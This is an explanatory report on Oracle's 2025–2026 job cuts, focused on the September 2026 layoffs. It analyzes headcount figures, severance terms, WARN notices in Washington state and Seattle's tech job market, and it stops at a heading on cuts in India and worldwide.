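# Oracle's September 2026 layoffs in the United States and India

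## Oracle and its job cuts before September 2026

In mid-September 2026, the American software and cloud computing company Oracle laid off employees across the United States and India. It had already cut jobs in August 2025, in September 2025 and, on a much larger scale, on March 31, 2026. Between May 31, 2025, and May 31, 2026, its workforce shrank from about 162,000 to about 141,000. Over the same twelve months, it spent more than two and a half times as much on data centers and other long-lived assets as it had the year before.

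### What Oracle sells

Larry Ellison founded Oracle in 1977 and is still its executive chair and chief technology officer. The company, based in Austin, Texas, is best known for its database software, which large organizations use to store and look up records. It also sells software for accounting, personnel, supply chains and sales, and, since buying the health-records company Cerner, hospital systems. Java, a widely used programming language, is also an Oracle product.

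Oracle still sells permanent licenses for older programs such as PeopleSoft, JD Edwards, Siebel and its E-Business Suite. Customers install these programs on their own computers and pay Oracle a yearly fee for support. Newer programs, such as the Fusion applications and NetSuite, run in Oracle's data centers, and customers pay a subscription to use them through a web browser.

Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI) is the part of the company that rents out processors, storage and networks, including the graphics processors on which AI companies train and run their models. According to Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, OCI's revenue grew by 77 percent in a year, from $10.2 billion to $18.1 billion. Revenue from cloud application subscriptions grew by 11 percent, to $15.9 billion. Support fees for licensed software were still the largest source of revenue,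 at $19.8 billion, but rose by only 1 percent, and sales of new licenses fell by 9 percent. Hardware and consulting made up most of the rest of the company's $67.4 billion in revenue.

A few very large customers are driving OCI's growth. Reuters' *Oracle plans thousands of job cuts as data center costs rise* (2026) mentions a $300 billion deal with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and lists Elon Musk's xAI and the social media company Meta as other customers. Oracle has to build or lease the data centers before it can collect most of that money, and investors had begun to worry about how it would pay for them. Oracle's leadership also changed with its business. In September 2025 Clay Magouyrk, until then the head of OCI, became joint chief executive with Mike Sicilia, who had run Oracle's industry-specific software.

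### The fiscal year and some terms

Oracle's fiscal year runs from June 1 to May 31 and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends. All three earlier rounds of job cuts fell in fiscal 2026, which began on June 1, 2025. The September 2026 layoffs fall in fiscal 2027.

A reduction in force, which employees often call a "RIF", is an employer's permanent removal of jobs, as distinct from firing a person for misconduct. Severance is money an employer pays a dismissed employee beyond wages already earned. In the United States, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires large employers to give at least 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. The WARN notices they file with the states often contain the only official figures on a round of layoffs. Because of the notice period, an employee's last day of work can come weeks before the separation date, when employment legally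 ends.

In fiscal 2026 Oracle's operations brought in $32.0 billion in cash. The company spent $55.7 billion on capital expenditure, meaning long-lived assets, which for Oracle are now mainly data centers and the equipment inside them. Its free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, was minus $23.7 billion, compared with minus $0.4 billion a year earlier. A company with negative free cash flow has to cover the shortfall by borrowing, issuing shares, selling assets or drawing on savings.

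### August and September 2025

Oracle had laid off workers before its cuts in the summer of 2025. CRN's *Oracle Layoffs Hit Employees With OCI, Media Services, Sovereign Cloud*, citing the trade site Fierce Network, mentions hundreds of layoffs the previous November and thousands in March.

The August round became public on August 13, 2025, through notices to the states of California and Washington. They covered 143 people in Redwood City, California, and 161 in Seattle. CRN found that the California notices covered more than 85 software developers and more than 40 directors, managers and vice presidents of software development. The jobs were to end between October 13 and 15.

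Several people who wrote on LinkedIn about losing their jobs had worked for OCI, the fastest-growing part of the company. They had worked on its media services or on "sovereign" cloud systems, which Oracle builds for customers whose data must stay under a particular country's rules. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, relayed a report that the cuts had also hit data center technicians and project managers on an AI team, and that they extended to Canada and India. At the same time, Oracle was advertising 235 open positions in Seattle. According to CRN, Bloomberg reported that Oracle was still hiring for its cloud business and that some of the dismissals were related to performance.

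No one has published a count of the people Oracle laid off worldwide in August, but one former employee told CRN that the total could be in the thousands. TechRadar's *Oracle cuts hundreds of jobs as AI push continues* cautions that WARN filings may not cover every layoff in the United States. The filings do not cover layoffs in other countries.

Less than three weeks later, Oracle filed more layoff notices. Layoff Tracker, a website that compiles official notices, lists four dated September 2, 2025: 187 people in Redwood City, 36 in Pleasanton and 31 in Santa Clara, all in California, and 101 in Seattle. The total of 355 was slightly higher than in the August notices for the same two states. The listed end date for the jobs was November 3. GeekWire reported that engineers and salespeople were among those who posted about the cuts. Oracle filed a few more notices on October 1, each for four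 people or fewer.

### March 31, 2026

The round of March 2026 was much larger, and outsiders had expected it for weeks. On February 2 the trade publication Capacity (2026) reported on a research note in which the investment bank TD Cowen said Oracle might cut up to 30,000 jobs to help finance its data centers. On March 5 Bloomberg News reported that Oracle was planning thousands of job cuts because building them had left it short of cash.

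On Tuesday, March 31, Oracle employees in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and other countries received termination emails, according to The Next Web (2026). *Oracle apparently starts layoff wave* (heise online, 2026) summarizes posts in which laid-off staff named Oracle Health, sales, cloud, customer success and NetSuite as affected divisions. Michael Shepherd, a senior manager who kept his job, wrote on LinkedIn that senior engineers, architects, operations leaders and program managers had been laid off. CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, put the number of layoffs in the thousands, and Oracle declined to comment, according to RTÉ's *Oracle begins layoffs affecting thousands, CNBC reports* (2026).

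More precise totals soon circulated, ranging from 10,000 to 30,000, but neither figure comes from a count of dismissals. The lower one comes from a single employee, who told the BBC that about 10,000 people were believed to have lost their jobs, based on a drop in the number of staff active on Slack, the company's internal messaging system (BBC, *Thousands lose their jobs in deep cuts at tech giant Oracle*, 2026). Such a drop is a reasonable clue when an employer cuts off access at once, but it is a rough one because people also become inactive on Slack for other reasons.

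The figure of 30,000 came from a forecast TD Cowen made two months before the layoffs, but news reports gradually stopped presenting it as a forecast. On the day of the layoffs, The Next Web gave 20,000 to 30,000 as the bank's estimate of the cuts then under way, or "roughly 18%" of the workforce, a share that fits only the top of that range. In early April, The Independent's *Tech giant reveals which roles are being cut to fund AI projects* (2026) presented up to 30,000 layoffs as Oracle's own plan. By June, Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (2026) described 10,000 to 30,000 as the number of employees who had reportedly received the email.

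The firmer figures are local. Oracle notified Washington state of 491 job losses, and The Independent reported 539 in Kansas City, Missouri.

### The headcount in the annual reports

Oracle published its next headcount on June 22, 2026, in its annual report for fiscal 2026. On May 31 it had about 141,000 full-time employees, 49,000 of them in the United States and 92,000 abroad. Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2025) lists 162,000 for a year earlier, so the headcount fell by 21,000, or 13 percent.

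| | May 31, 2025 | May 31, 2026 | Change | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All full-time employees** | 162,000 | 141,000 | −21,000 | −13 |
| United States | 58,000 | 49,000 | −9,000 | −16 |
| Other countries | 104,000 | 92,000 | −12,000 | −12 |
| Research and development | 50,000 | 43,000 | −7,000 | −14 |
| Sales and marketing | 31,000 | 25,000 | −6,000 | −19 |
| Services | 37,000 | 34,000 | −3,000 | −8 |
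| Cloud and software | 29,000 | 26,000 | −3,000 | −10 |
| General and administrative | 12,000 | 11,000 | −1,000 | −8 |
| Hardware | 3,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 | (too small to say) |

The category Oracle calls "cloud and software" in 2026 was called "cloud services and license support operations" in 2025. It covers the people who run and support the products. Oracle counts those who write the software under research and development.

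Oracle's headcount fell by more abroad than in the United States, but the American workforce shrank by a larger percentage. It made up 36 percent of the company's employees at the start of the year and accounted for 43 percent of the decline. Neither table lists India separately, so the figures do not show how much of the decline abroad took place there.

By line of business, research and development lost the most people, and sales and marketing lost the largest share of its staff. Together they made up half of Oracle's workforce in May 2025 and 13,000 of the 21,000 people it lost. Oracle rounds these numbers to the nearest thousand or so, so hardware, a small group, may have lost a few hundred people or well over a thousand, and a percentage would mean little. Even allowing for rounding, sales and marketing shrank by between 16 and 22 percent, more than research and development did.

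Oracle spent $320 million less on sales and marketing than in fiscal 2025 and attributed the drop mainly to lower employee costs, which fits the decline in sales staff. In research and development, employee costs rose by $234 million even though the department ended the year with 7,000 fewer people. This is probably due in part to timing, since the largest round of cuts came only two months before the year ended and so affected the year-end headcount more than the full year's expenses. Share-based pay, which Oracle includes in these costs, also increased.

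### Why 21,000 is not the number of layoffs

Engadget treated the annual report's figure as a count of layoffs. It reported in its headline that Oracle laid off 21,000 people, and in the article it called this a more concrete number of those who had lost their jobs. Reuters, in a story carried by Cyprus Mail (2026), was more careful in its opening line, reporting that the total workforce had declined by about 21,000.

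The difference between two headcounts is a net change. People join a company during the year, and people leave it for reasons other than a layoff: they resign, retire or lose their jobs for misconduct. The number of layoffs follows from the net fall only if the other movements are known:

layoffs = net fall + people who joined − people who left for other reasons

Oracle's reported headcount fell by 21,000 in fiscal 2026, but the number of layoffs may have been lower or higher because headcount also depends on hiring, resignations and retirements. As a hypothetical example, if 12,000 employees resigned or retired, the same decline would result from 14,000 layoffs with 5,000 hires or 24,000 layoffs with 15,000 hires.

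Oracle hired people during the year. It had the open positions in Seattle, and according to its annual report, it filled 20 percent of its open positions above entry level with its own staff, which suggests that most of the others went to people from outside. Some employees also resigned, as they do at any company of this size. For the March round alone to have reached 30,000, with everyone off the books by May 31, new hires would have had to outnumber all other departures by at least 9,000 over the year. That would be a lot of net hiring for a company making such cuts, which is a reason to doubt the upper end of the range.

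Layoffs, and not just resignations, clearly accounted for a large part of the decline, though the number of layoffs is uncertain. Restructuring expenses, which are largely severance, rose from $299 million in fiscal 2025 to $1.78 billion in fiscal 2026, and people who resign do not normally receive severance. Oracle wrote in the same report that it had made cuts under an existing restructuring plan and that its adoption of AI had led to some reductions.

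Oracle took its headcount on May 31, 2026, one day before the 491 jobs in Washington state ended. Those in Kansas City ended in late May or early June. If the company counted people as employees until their separation date, its total of 141,000 includes everyone in the Washington group and perhaps some in Kansas City, although they had received notice two months earlier. Their departures would then reduce the fiscal 2027 headcount, along with the layoffs of September 2026.

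## How staff were dismissed and what they were offered

Oracle sent the termination emails on Monday, September 14, 2026. Many reports carry later dates, but *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered the layoffs that same afternoon. By then people were already posting on LinkedIn, Reddit and the workplace forum Blind that they had lost their jobs. Some staff had expected the emails on September 1 and, when none arrived, began watching the user count on Slack for signs of a layoff, according to Tech Times UK's *Oracle's Cold 6 AM Layoff Emails Hit Staff* (2026).

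Most accounts of the day are based on a report by Business Insider, which heard from three affected employees and obtained a copy of the email. Other outlets repeated its story, so their agreement adds little independent confirmation.

### The email

Oracle emailed employees at about 6 a.m. to tell them that it had eliminated their roles as part of a "broader organizational change" and that "today is your last working day". The email was signed "Oracle Leadership". The Pioneer's *Oracle begins a fresh round of layoffs in India* (2026) reports the same wording in the Indian dismissals.

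The rest of the message, which Tech Times UK printed at length, was mostly about paperwork. Oracle would send severance details and a termination date through DocuSign, an electronic signature service, and employees had to sign before they could receive severance. They also had to enter a personal email address in an online form so that Oracle could send them separation documents and answers to common questions. Their access to computers, email, voicemail and files would end "soon", and they were not to copy or keep any confidential information. Oracle referred them to a human resources web page for further questions.

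The instructions were awkward to follow because the DocuSign message was to go to the employee's Oracle email account, which Oracle was about to close. Anyone who had already lost access also could not easily open the email with the link to the form.

The email gave the last day of work, but the separation date came in later documents. For staff in Washington state, that date fell in November because of the legal notice period.

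Oracle gave its "current business needs" as the reason for the decision. The printed text does not mention AI, data centers or the employee's performance. An Oracle spokesperson did not respond to Business Insider or to the Indian business site Moneycontrol, according to The Pioneer. CRN also asked for comment and published its article without a reply.

### Loss of access

Some employees learned of their dismissal before the email came. Chowdhury (2026) reported in *‘We are grateful’* that their federated logins, which let one company account open many separate systems, stopped working first, and then Slack disconnected.

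A Reddit user gave a more exact timeline, saying that Oracle disabled logins at 4 a.m. Eastern Time, cut off Slack in waves between 5 and 5:30, and sent the emails at 6. The user told colleagues that anyone who still had access was safe. Tech Times UK, which collected this and other posts, had not verified them. Business Insider also found that some people lost access before they received notice, which supports the general order of events but not the exact times.

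The sources also disagree about the time zone. The Jerusalem Post's *Oracle employees received 6 AM email* puts the emails at around 6 a.m. local time, which would mean Oracle sent them in stages across the country. The Reddit timeline implies that they all went out at 6 a.m. Eastern, which is 3 a.m. in California.

One Reddit user, who claimed to have worked at an Oracle site in Texas, discovered the layoff when their badge failed to open the gate. The employee had lost access to Slack and other accounts, but connected to the company network from outside the building, found the termination email and forwarded it to a personal address. They had joined Oracle on February 2 and were rated "Meets Expectations". Another user complained of getting only an impersonal email after 24 years in software quality assurance.

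### Severance pay

Oracle offered employees in the United States four weeks of base salary plus one week for each year of service. In its annual report it gave the average tenure of its employees as eight years, according to Verdict's *Oracle slashes 21000 jobs*. An employee with that tenure would therefore receive

4 weeks + 8 weeks = 12 weeks of base salary.

For someone earning $130,000 a year, or $2,500 a week, that comes to $30,000 before tax.

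The figure may be a week lower. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Caps Severance At 26 Weeks As Layoffs Sweep India Operations*, also relaying Business Insider, describes the formula as four weeks for the first year and one week for each year after it. Eight years of service would then bring 4 + 7 = 11 weeks, or $27,500 in the same example. This description is probably more accurate because it matches Oracle's standing policy and includes a rule for partial years, under which a final six months or more count as a full year.

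Reports also differ on whether severance has a limit. The day after the layoffs, Chowdhury wrote that the September documents reportedly gave none, although Oracle's standing policy limits severance to 26 weeks. Free Press Journal later reported that the 26-week limit did apply. Both can be right, because the email made severance subject to the company's severance plan, and a limit in the plan would apply even if an employee's letter did not mention it.

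Employees would reach such a limit only after 22 years under the more generous version of the formula, or 23 under the other. The employee with 24 years in quality assurance would lose one or two weeks of pay. About 31 percent of Oracle's employees have been there for at least ten years, but most of them may still be well below the limit.

Under the standing policy, Oracle counts service from an employee's most recent hiring date. Someone who worked there for ten years, left, and returned three years ago would get credit for only three years, and would therefore receive six or seven weeks of pay instead of 16 or 17.

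Oracle pays employees about three weeks after they sign a severance agreement and return company equipment. Employees it rehires within six months may have to repay part of the money.

### Shares, bonuses and health insurance

Many technology workers receive part of their pay as restricted stock units (RSUs), which vest, or turn into shares, if the employee is still at the company on a set date. Oracle cancels departing employees' unvested RSUs and unvested stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price), but employees keep RSUs that have vested. They typically have three months to use vested options, or one month if the options came from a company that Oracle acquired, according to Free Press Journal.

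Oracle cancels unvested options when employment ends, not on the last day of work. If Oracle applies the same rule to RSUs, a person whose employment ends in November would still receive shares that vest in October. A later separation date could then be worth more to some employees than an extra week or two of severance.

Employees stop earning commissions on their last working day, but Oracle still pays those already earned. They lose eligibility for the corporate bonus when their job ends. Those who were setting aside part of their pay to buy Oracle shares get their current contributions back without interest, unless they leave during a purchase window. One window ran from September 16 to 30, just after the layoffs.

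The September severance reports do not mention health coverage, so the terms of the March round are only a guide to what Oracle may have offered. In an open letter that April, a group of laid-off employees wrote that Oracle had ended their health insurance ten days after giving notice (the Core Group (2026), *To: Oracle Leadership*). COBRA, a US federal law, generally lets former employees stay on an employer's health plan, but they usually have to pay the full premium.

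### Comparison with March 2026

Oracle had handled its March layoffs in much the same way. It notified US staff by email early in the morning, and some lost access to its systems from 3 a.m. Pacific Time, according to IBTimes UK's *Oracle Layoff Cuts Ties With 30,000 Workers*. Severance in both rounds was four weeks' pay for the first year of service and one week's pay for each later year, up to 26 weeks in total.

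Between the two rounds, some of the people laid off in March tried to get better terms. In their letter, the Core Group asked for 16 weeks of pay plus two weeks for each year a person had worked at Oracle, counting all of their time there. They also asked the company to release RSUs due to vest within six months and to pay for six months of health insurance. They objected to the severance agreement's broad release of legal claims against the company and wanted Oracle to drop any non-compete obligations.

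The group also asked Oracle to keep foreign workers on H-1B visas formally employed until at least June 1, because their right to stay in the country depends on having a job. It accused Oracle of classifying employees as remote, sometimes retroactively, to avoid giving them the full legal notice. In the letter, the group asked for a separate review of anyone Oracle had dismissed during or soon after medical or family leave.

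The Core Group claimed more than 200 confirmed signers and said that over 600 people had been in contact. Even the larger number is a small share of the thousands laid off in that round. The group gave Oracle until April 21 to acknowledge the letter. NDTV's *Laid-Off Oracle Employees Tried To Negotiate Severance After Mass Job Cuts* reports that an employee told TechCrunch that Oracle declined to negotiate. The September formula shows no sign of a later concession on pay.

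Other large software companies offer more. Salesforce gives at least nine or 13 weeks, depending on the job, plus three weeks for each year of service, up to 30 weeks, according to Chowdhury. Some employees in Microsoft's latest round could receive up to 39 weeks. The table shows what the formulas give for three lengths of service, with Oracle's 26-week limit applied.

| Weeks of base pay after | 2 years | 8 years | 24 years |
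|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, one week for every year | 6 | 12 | 26 |
| Oracle, one week for every year after the first | 5 | 11 | 26 |
| Salesforce | 15 or 19 | 30 | 30 |
| Demand of the March group | 20 | 32 | 64 |

The gap is widest in the middle of a career. After eight years, a Salesforce employee would have reached that company's maximum, while an Oracle employee would get less than half as much. After 24 years, the difference would be only four weeks.

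In October, Oracle also invited some US employees to leave voluntarily. *Oracle expands voluntary separation program for eligible US workers* (Chowdhury, 2026) put the severance at six weeks. If that is the whole payment, an employee with eight years of service would receive about half what the September formula provides.

### Which jobs Oracle cut in the United States

*Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success* (Millward, 2026) gives the broadest account of the jobs affected, based on dozens of LinkedIn posts by people identifying themselves as former Oracle employees. Their jobs ranged across OCI, NetSuite and the health business.

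Several of the dismissed staff had built or run OCI. One worked on the systems that control which operators can enter Oracle's cloud, and another was a program manager who tried to get failed graphics processors at OCI's sites back into service for customers. Oracle thus cut at least one job tied directly to its supply of AI computing power while it kept hiring for AI and data center roles, as Hale (2026) reported in *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring*.

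One post came from a senior software engineer in the health business who had built systems for processing large sets of patient data. Another came from a support engineer with 12 years at Oracle who handled difficult faults in Fusion, PeopleSoft and software for the US Department of Defense. A cloud security engineer who investigated attacks and an engineer who had prepared product demonstrations for the sales teams also posted.

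Several of those laid off were customer success managers, who help existing customers get more use out of Oracle's products. One had been with the company for about 26 years and another for about six. On Reddit, a user from Oracle's CSS organization, which also works with existing customers, wrote that half of the team had gone, including directors and managers. Millward also found laid-off staff who had worked with Oracle's outside partners. Rhos Dyke, who runs the Oracle practice at one such partner, Acropolis Advisors, expected the layoffs to bring more work to such firms.

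Dozens of posts show that the cuts extended beyond one product and beyond junior staff. The LinkedIn profiles include people who had spent about a year at Oracle and others who had spent decades there. The profiles are also independent of Business Insider's three sources, so they are useful evidence that the layoffs were widespread.

LinkedIn posts are a poor guide to the proportion of layoffs in each job or department. People choose whether to post, and those looking for a new job in sales or engineering may have more reason to do so than those who are retiring or who fear putting their severance at risk. Users also write their own job descriptions. Even if customer success managers made up a third of the posts, they may not have made up a third of the layoffs, and a department that does not appear may still have lost people.

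Comparing departments requires knowing how many people each employed before the layoffs and how many it lost. Business Insider saw an internal document that came closer to this, showing cuts of more than 10 percent in some teams, according to Tech Times UK. That figure covers only those teams, so it can't be applied to Oracle's US workforce as a whole.

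## The 359 jobs cut in Washington state

Oracle notified Washington state that it would lay off 359 people who worked at two Seattle offices or remotely. LinkedIn posts and employees' accounts of the September layoffs don't include an overall total.

### How a WARN notice works

The federal WARN Act applies to employers with at least 100 full-time employees and covers site closures and mass layoffs. Employers must give 60 days' written notice to the employees or their union, the state office that helps dislocated workers, and the chief elected official of the local government, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. They must also tell employees whether the layoff is permanent and when their own jobs will end.

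A large layoff can fall outside the federal law because the test applies to each site separately. According to a Washington State Legislature summary of the Act, a layoff of 50 to 499 people counts only if they make up at least 33 percent of the active workforce at a single site. An office with 1,500 employees could therefore lay off 400 of them, or 27 percent, without giving federal notice. The percentage does not matter for layoffs of 500 or more.

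This test is hard to apply to remote employees. Under a federal regulation, people who work away from the employer's regular sites are counted at their home base, the office that assigns their work, or the office to which they report. A programmer who lives in Spokane and reports to a manager in Seattle would normally count toward the Seattle office. But the regulation dates from 1989 and gives railroad workers, bus drivers and salespeople as examples. It is less clear how it applies to a team whose members all work from home in different states.

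Staff laid off in March 2026 complained that Oracle had classified people as remote to avoid giving them full notice. An employee who does not count toward any large site may have no right to notice under the federal law.

### Washington's law of 2025

Washington's own layoff-notice law took effect on July 27, 2025. It applies to employers with 50 or more full-time employees and also sets a 60-day notice period, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report*. The law defines a mass layoff as one affecting at least 50 full-time employees within 30 days. It has no 33 percent test, so the office in the example above would have to give notice.

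Accounts of the law differ on whether those 50 people must all work at one site. The Washington Employment Security Department, which receives the notices, describes the threshold as 50 people "at a single site of employment" in *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies*. The law firm Seyfarth reads the law as allowing layoffs at several sites to be added together. If so, which office a remote employee belongs to would matter much less. The department does not mention remote staff in its guidance, but it advises employers to report a layoff if they are in doubt.

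Oracle probably had to give notice under state law, not federal law. Even if all 359 people had worked at one office, they would have met the federal threshold of 33 percent of its staff only if it had fewer than about 1,090 employees. Oracle had roughly 3,900 people in the Seattle area in 2025, but it has not published headcounts by office, so this conclusion is an inference.

The state also requires more information than the federal government does. An employer must list the job titles, names and addresses of the people affected. It must disclose any "bumping rights", which let a senior employee take a junior colleague's job instead of being laid off. It must also say whether it is moving the work elsewhere or giving it to contractors, and the law firm Littler notes that employees' notices must include this too.

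The Washington Employment Security Department posts the notices online without the employees' personal details. The state legislature made the names and addresses confidential in 2026, and a rule in the department's *WSR 26-06-021* (2026) provides for the department to use them to offer those employees services. Local teams can help them claim unemployment insurance, look for work or retrain.

Employers may not include workers who are on Washington's paid family or medical leave in a mass layoff, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. Employees who believe their employer broke the law have three years to sue. The department can investigate a complaint, but only a court can decide whether the employer violated the law.

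Washington has also widened access to unemployment benefits for people who volunteer for a layoff, if their jobs end on or after June 14, 2026, according to Seyfarth. The change could affect people who accepted Oracle's October offer to leave voluntarily, though whether they qualify may depend on the terms of Oracle's program.

### Why the last working day and the separation date differ

The last working day in Oracle's email was September 14, and the separation date in its notice to the state was November 13. The dates are exactly 60 days apart:

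16 days in September + 31 days in October + 13 days in November = 60 days.

An employer may not order a mass layoff "until the end of a 60-day period that begins after" it gives notice, according to Counsel Stack's *Washington Statutes § 49.45.020* (2026). If Oracle gave notice on Monday, September 14, the period ran from Tuesday, September 15, through Friday, November 13, and Oracle gave the minimum notice required by law.

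This count is correct only if the state and the employees both received proper notice on September 14. WARN requires employers to tell employees their separation date, so the formal notice was probably among the documents sent after the email. KIRO 7's *Oracle laying off more than 350 employees in Seattle* (2026), published that Thursday, confirms only that Oracle had notified everyone individually earlier in the week.

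Reports on the layoffs do not describe how Oracle pays its Washington staff during these weeks. An employer can keep paying people without giving them work until their separation date, and the November date suggests that Oracle did this. If an employer instead ends the jobs early without proper notice, it owes back pay for each day of the violation, up to 60 days, and the value of lost benefits, including medical costs. It can also face a penalty of up to $500 a day unless it pays what it owes within three weeks of the layoff.

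There are 44 working days between September 15 and November 13, counting public holidays as paid days. For an employee with a salary of $130,000, or $500 per working day, the pay would be

44 days × $500 = $22,000 before tax.

Severance is normally paid in addition to wages. If Oracle does this, an employee with eight years of service would receive almost nine weeks of pay for the notice period and another 11 or 12 weeks in severance. An employee with the same salary in a state without its own notice law might receive only the severance if the layoffs at their site fell below the federal threshold.

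### What Oracle told the state

The affected offices are both in Seattle, in the Russell Investments Center at 1301 Second Avenue and at 2025 Fifth Avenue. Wixey (2026), in *Oracle to lay off 359 Washington workers in November*, also mentions remote employees, who work in Washington according to KIRO 7. Not all of the 359 therefore lived in Seattle or worked in an office there, although some headlines place the whole group in the city.

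Oracle said that the layoffs were permanent, that neither office was closing, and that employees had no bumping rights, which is usual without a union contract that provides them. It also said that the layoffs did not result from relocating or contracting out its operations or the affected positions, and that it did not expect them to lead to either. The state does not certify such statements when it posts a notice.

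Oracle gave the reason as "a reduction in force and other terminations". RTÉ reported that Oracle had used the same phrase for its Washington layoffs in March. The wording does not specify what the "other terminations" were or how many of the 359 people they involved. It also does not mention AI, although the headline of Schlosser (2026), *Oracle cuts 359 Washington jobs in latest AI-driven layoffs*, connects the layoffs to it. Washington does not ask employers for a business reason beyond relocation and contracting out, so the lack of a reference to AI is weak evidence either way.

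The jobs included software developers and engineers, program managers, and directors of user experience design. Schlosser describes engineering and management roles as heavily affected. KIRO 7 gives no numbers with its examples, so they do not show how the 359 jobs were split between engineers and managers. Counting every job with "manager" in its title would also overstate the number of supervisors, because many program managers coordinate projects without supervising anyone.

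In the previous round, software developers held more than 230 of the 491 jobs in Oracle's March notice, according to Stiffler (2026), in *Oracle cuts 491 jobs in Washington state as it embraces AI-led engineering*. That was about 47 percent. The share may have been similar in September, since both rounds involved the same two kinds of location, but Oracle could also have chosen different teams.

### Oracle's Washington notices since August 2025

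News reports put Oracle's job cuts in Washington state at 161 for August 2025, 101 for September 2025, 491 for March 2026 and 359 for September 2026, a total of 1,112. The first three figures add up to 753, but Halverson (2026) counted 741 from August to March, 12 fewer, in *Oracle Laid Off 741 Seattle Employees in One Year*, a Seattle Times story based on state filings.

Two small differences in the records account for the gap. In a collection of official notices, US WARN layoff notices' *Oracle America* has 475 people for March instead of 491, and an additional notice for four people on October 1, 2025. With those figures, the total matches Halverson's exactly:

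161 + 101 + 4 + 475 = 741.

Oracle probably revised its March notice soon after filing it. Layoff Tracker has two records, one for 475 people and one for 491, with the same notice date, end date and location ("Seattle and Remote"). WARN Firehose's *Washington Layoffs* (2026), another collection of notices, includes both numbers and adds them together in its weekly total. If they were separate layoffs, Oracle would have cut 966 jobs in Washington that month, which contradicts Halverson's count.

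| Notice date | Jobs end | Days between | Location | First reported | Best current figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 13, 2025 | October 13, 2025 | 61 | Seattle | 161 | 161 |
| September 2, 2025 | November 3, 2025 | 62 | Seattle | 101 | 101 |
| October 1, 2025 | November 3, 2025 | 33 | Seattle | – | 4 |
| March 31, 2026 | June 1, 2026 | 62 | Seattle and remote | 491 | 475 |
| September 14, 2026 (notice to staff) | November 13, 2026 | 60 | Seattle and remote | 359 | 359 |
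| **Total** | | | | **1,112** | **1,100** |

The four jobs in the October notice were to end on the same day as the 101 in the September notice, so Oracle was probably adding people to that round. A layoff of four people would not have required a notice by itself.

The best total for the 13 months is therefore 1,100, though Oracle may revise the September figure, as it apparently did the one for March. The Washington Employment Security Department's database lists no new Oracle notices for October 1 to November 4, 2026.

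The 2025 notices may also leave out some remote employees. They list only Seattle as the location, while both large 2026 notices include remote staff. TechRadar reported a worker's suggestion that the August 2025 count may have missed remote employees. Part of the increase between the two years could therefore come from a change in whom Oracle included.

### How large a share of Oracle's local staff

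Oracle employed about 3,900 people in the Seattle area in June 2025, according to a Puget Sound Business Journal figure cited by MyNorthwest. The 1,100 layoffs are equal to 28 percent of that number, and the 359 in September 2026 are equal to 9 percent.

Using LinkedIn profiles, GeekWire estimated the local staff at more than 4,000 in August 2025 and more than 3,800 three weeks later. The share would be between 27 and 29 percent with either number, so the exact starting number makes little difference. LinkedIn is only a rough guide because people can be slow to update their profiles after changing jobs.

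A bigger problem is that the layoffs and the local headcount may cover different groups. The 2026 notices include remote employees anywhere in Washington, while the 3,900 figure is for the Seattle area. If Oracle had another 500 remote employees elsewhere in the state, for example, the 1,100 layoffs would be 25 percent of the combined staff.

As with the company-wide headcount, the 28 percent leaves out hiring and resignations, so it is not the amount by which the Seattle workforce shrank. If no one had been hired or had resigned, the 741 earlier layoffs would have left about 3,160 people, and the September round would have removed 11 percent of them. Many new hires would make that percentage lower, and many resignations would make it higher.

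Oracle's US workforce shrank by 16 percent in fiscal 2026. The 741 layoffs announced in Washington that year equal 19 percent of the company's June 2025 Seattle staff. The 19 percent figure leaves out hiring and resignations, but the two percentages are close enough that they give no strong reason to think Oracle singled out Seattle.

### Seattle's technology job market in 2026

The people Oracle laid off joined many other technology workers looking for jobs. Clarridge (2026), in *Seattle's smaller tech layoffs are adding up*, counted at least 20 publicly announced rounds of cuts in the Seattle area between January and late September. Amazon had cut nearly 2,200 jobs in Washington early in the year, Meta 1,395 and Microsoft 605. Oracle's total for 2026 was 850 by Clarridge's count, or 834 with the revised March figure.

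Smaller layoffs had become frequent in Washington by late summer. From early August, the real estate site Zillow cut 91 jobs in the state, Uber 93, the survey software company Qualtrics 117 and Amazon another 121. Google, Salesforce, TikTok and T-Mobile each cut between 52 and 77. Oracle's cut of 359 jobs was by far the largest of these.

Within weeks, Microsoft also cut 277 jobs in the Seattle region, as Bishop (2026) reported on September 25 in *Artists, game designers and producers hit hard as Microsoft cuts 277 jobs*. Software engineering lost the most jobs, 60, so some of those engineers may have been competing with former Oracle staff for work. A notice in early November covered about 95 Amazon employees, but Bishop (2026) found in *Filing* that these layoffs were part of a round Amazon had already announced.

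From the start of 2026 through August 18, employers in Seattle's King County and other counties gave layoff notices to 9,027 workers. Of these, 6,766 worked in the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and media. Oracle's March notice accounted for about 5 percent of the 9,027.

The number of jobs in the sector fell much less. King County had 800 fewer information jobs in July than a year earlier, and 6,700 more jobs overall. The employment figures also reflect hiring, while the notices cover a wider area and include some layoffs that had not yet taken effect. Washington's chief labor economist, Anneliese Vance-Sherman, told Clarridge that some people who receive notice find other positions and that the filings list planned layoffs, which are not always final.

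Vance-Sherman still sees a real change in the industry. Employment in Washington's information sector grew fast for years, fell in 2022 and 2023, and has stayed roughly flat since. Companies now hire about enough people to replace those who leave. King County's unemployment rate was 4.9 percent in July, compared with 4.5 percent for the state.

Data from the workforce research company Revelio Labs also suggest that slow hiring is a larger problem than the layoffs. The company estimates that more than 11,000 technology workers in Washington lost their jobs between May 2025 and April 2026, more than in any other state except California (Nickelsburg, 2026, *Washington state tech layoffs are second highest in the country*). Revelio's chief economist, Lisa Simon, said that many times more people were still working in technology than losing their jobs, but that the hiring rate had fallen month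 after month. Amazon had the most job openings in the state that spring, while Microsoft's openings had dropped by 46 percent in a month.

Some people have left the industry. OPB's *From coder to shuttle driver* (2026) describes Daniel DePaolo, a laid-off technology worker in West Seattle who took a job driving a shuttle bus for Microsoft employees. He had applied on a whim and thought the job was better than working in a restaurant.

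## How many jobs were cut in India and worldwide

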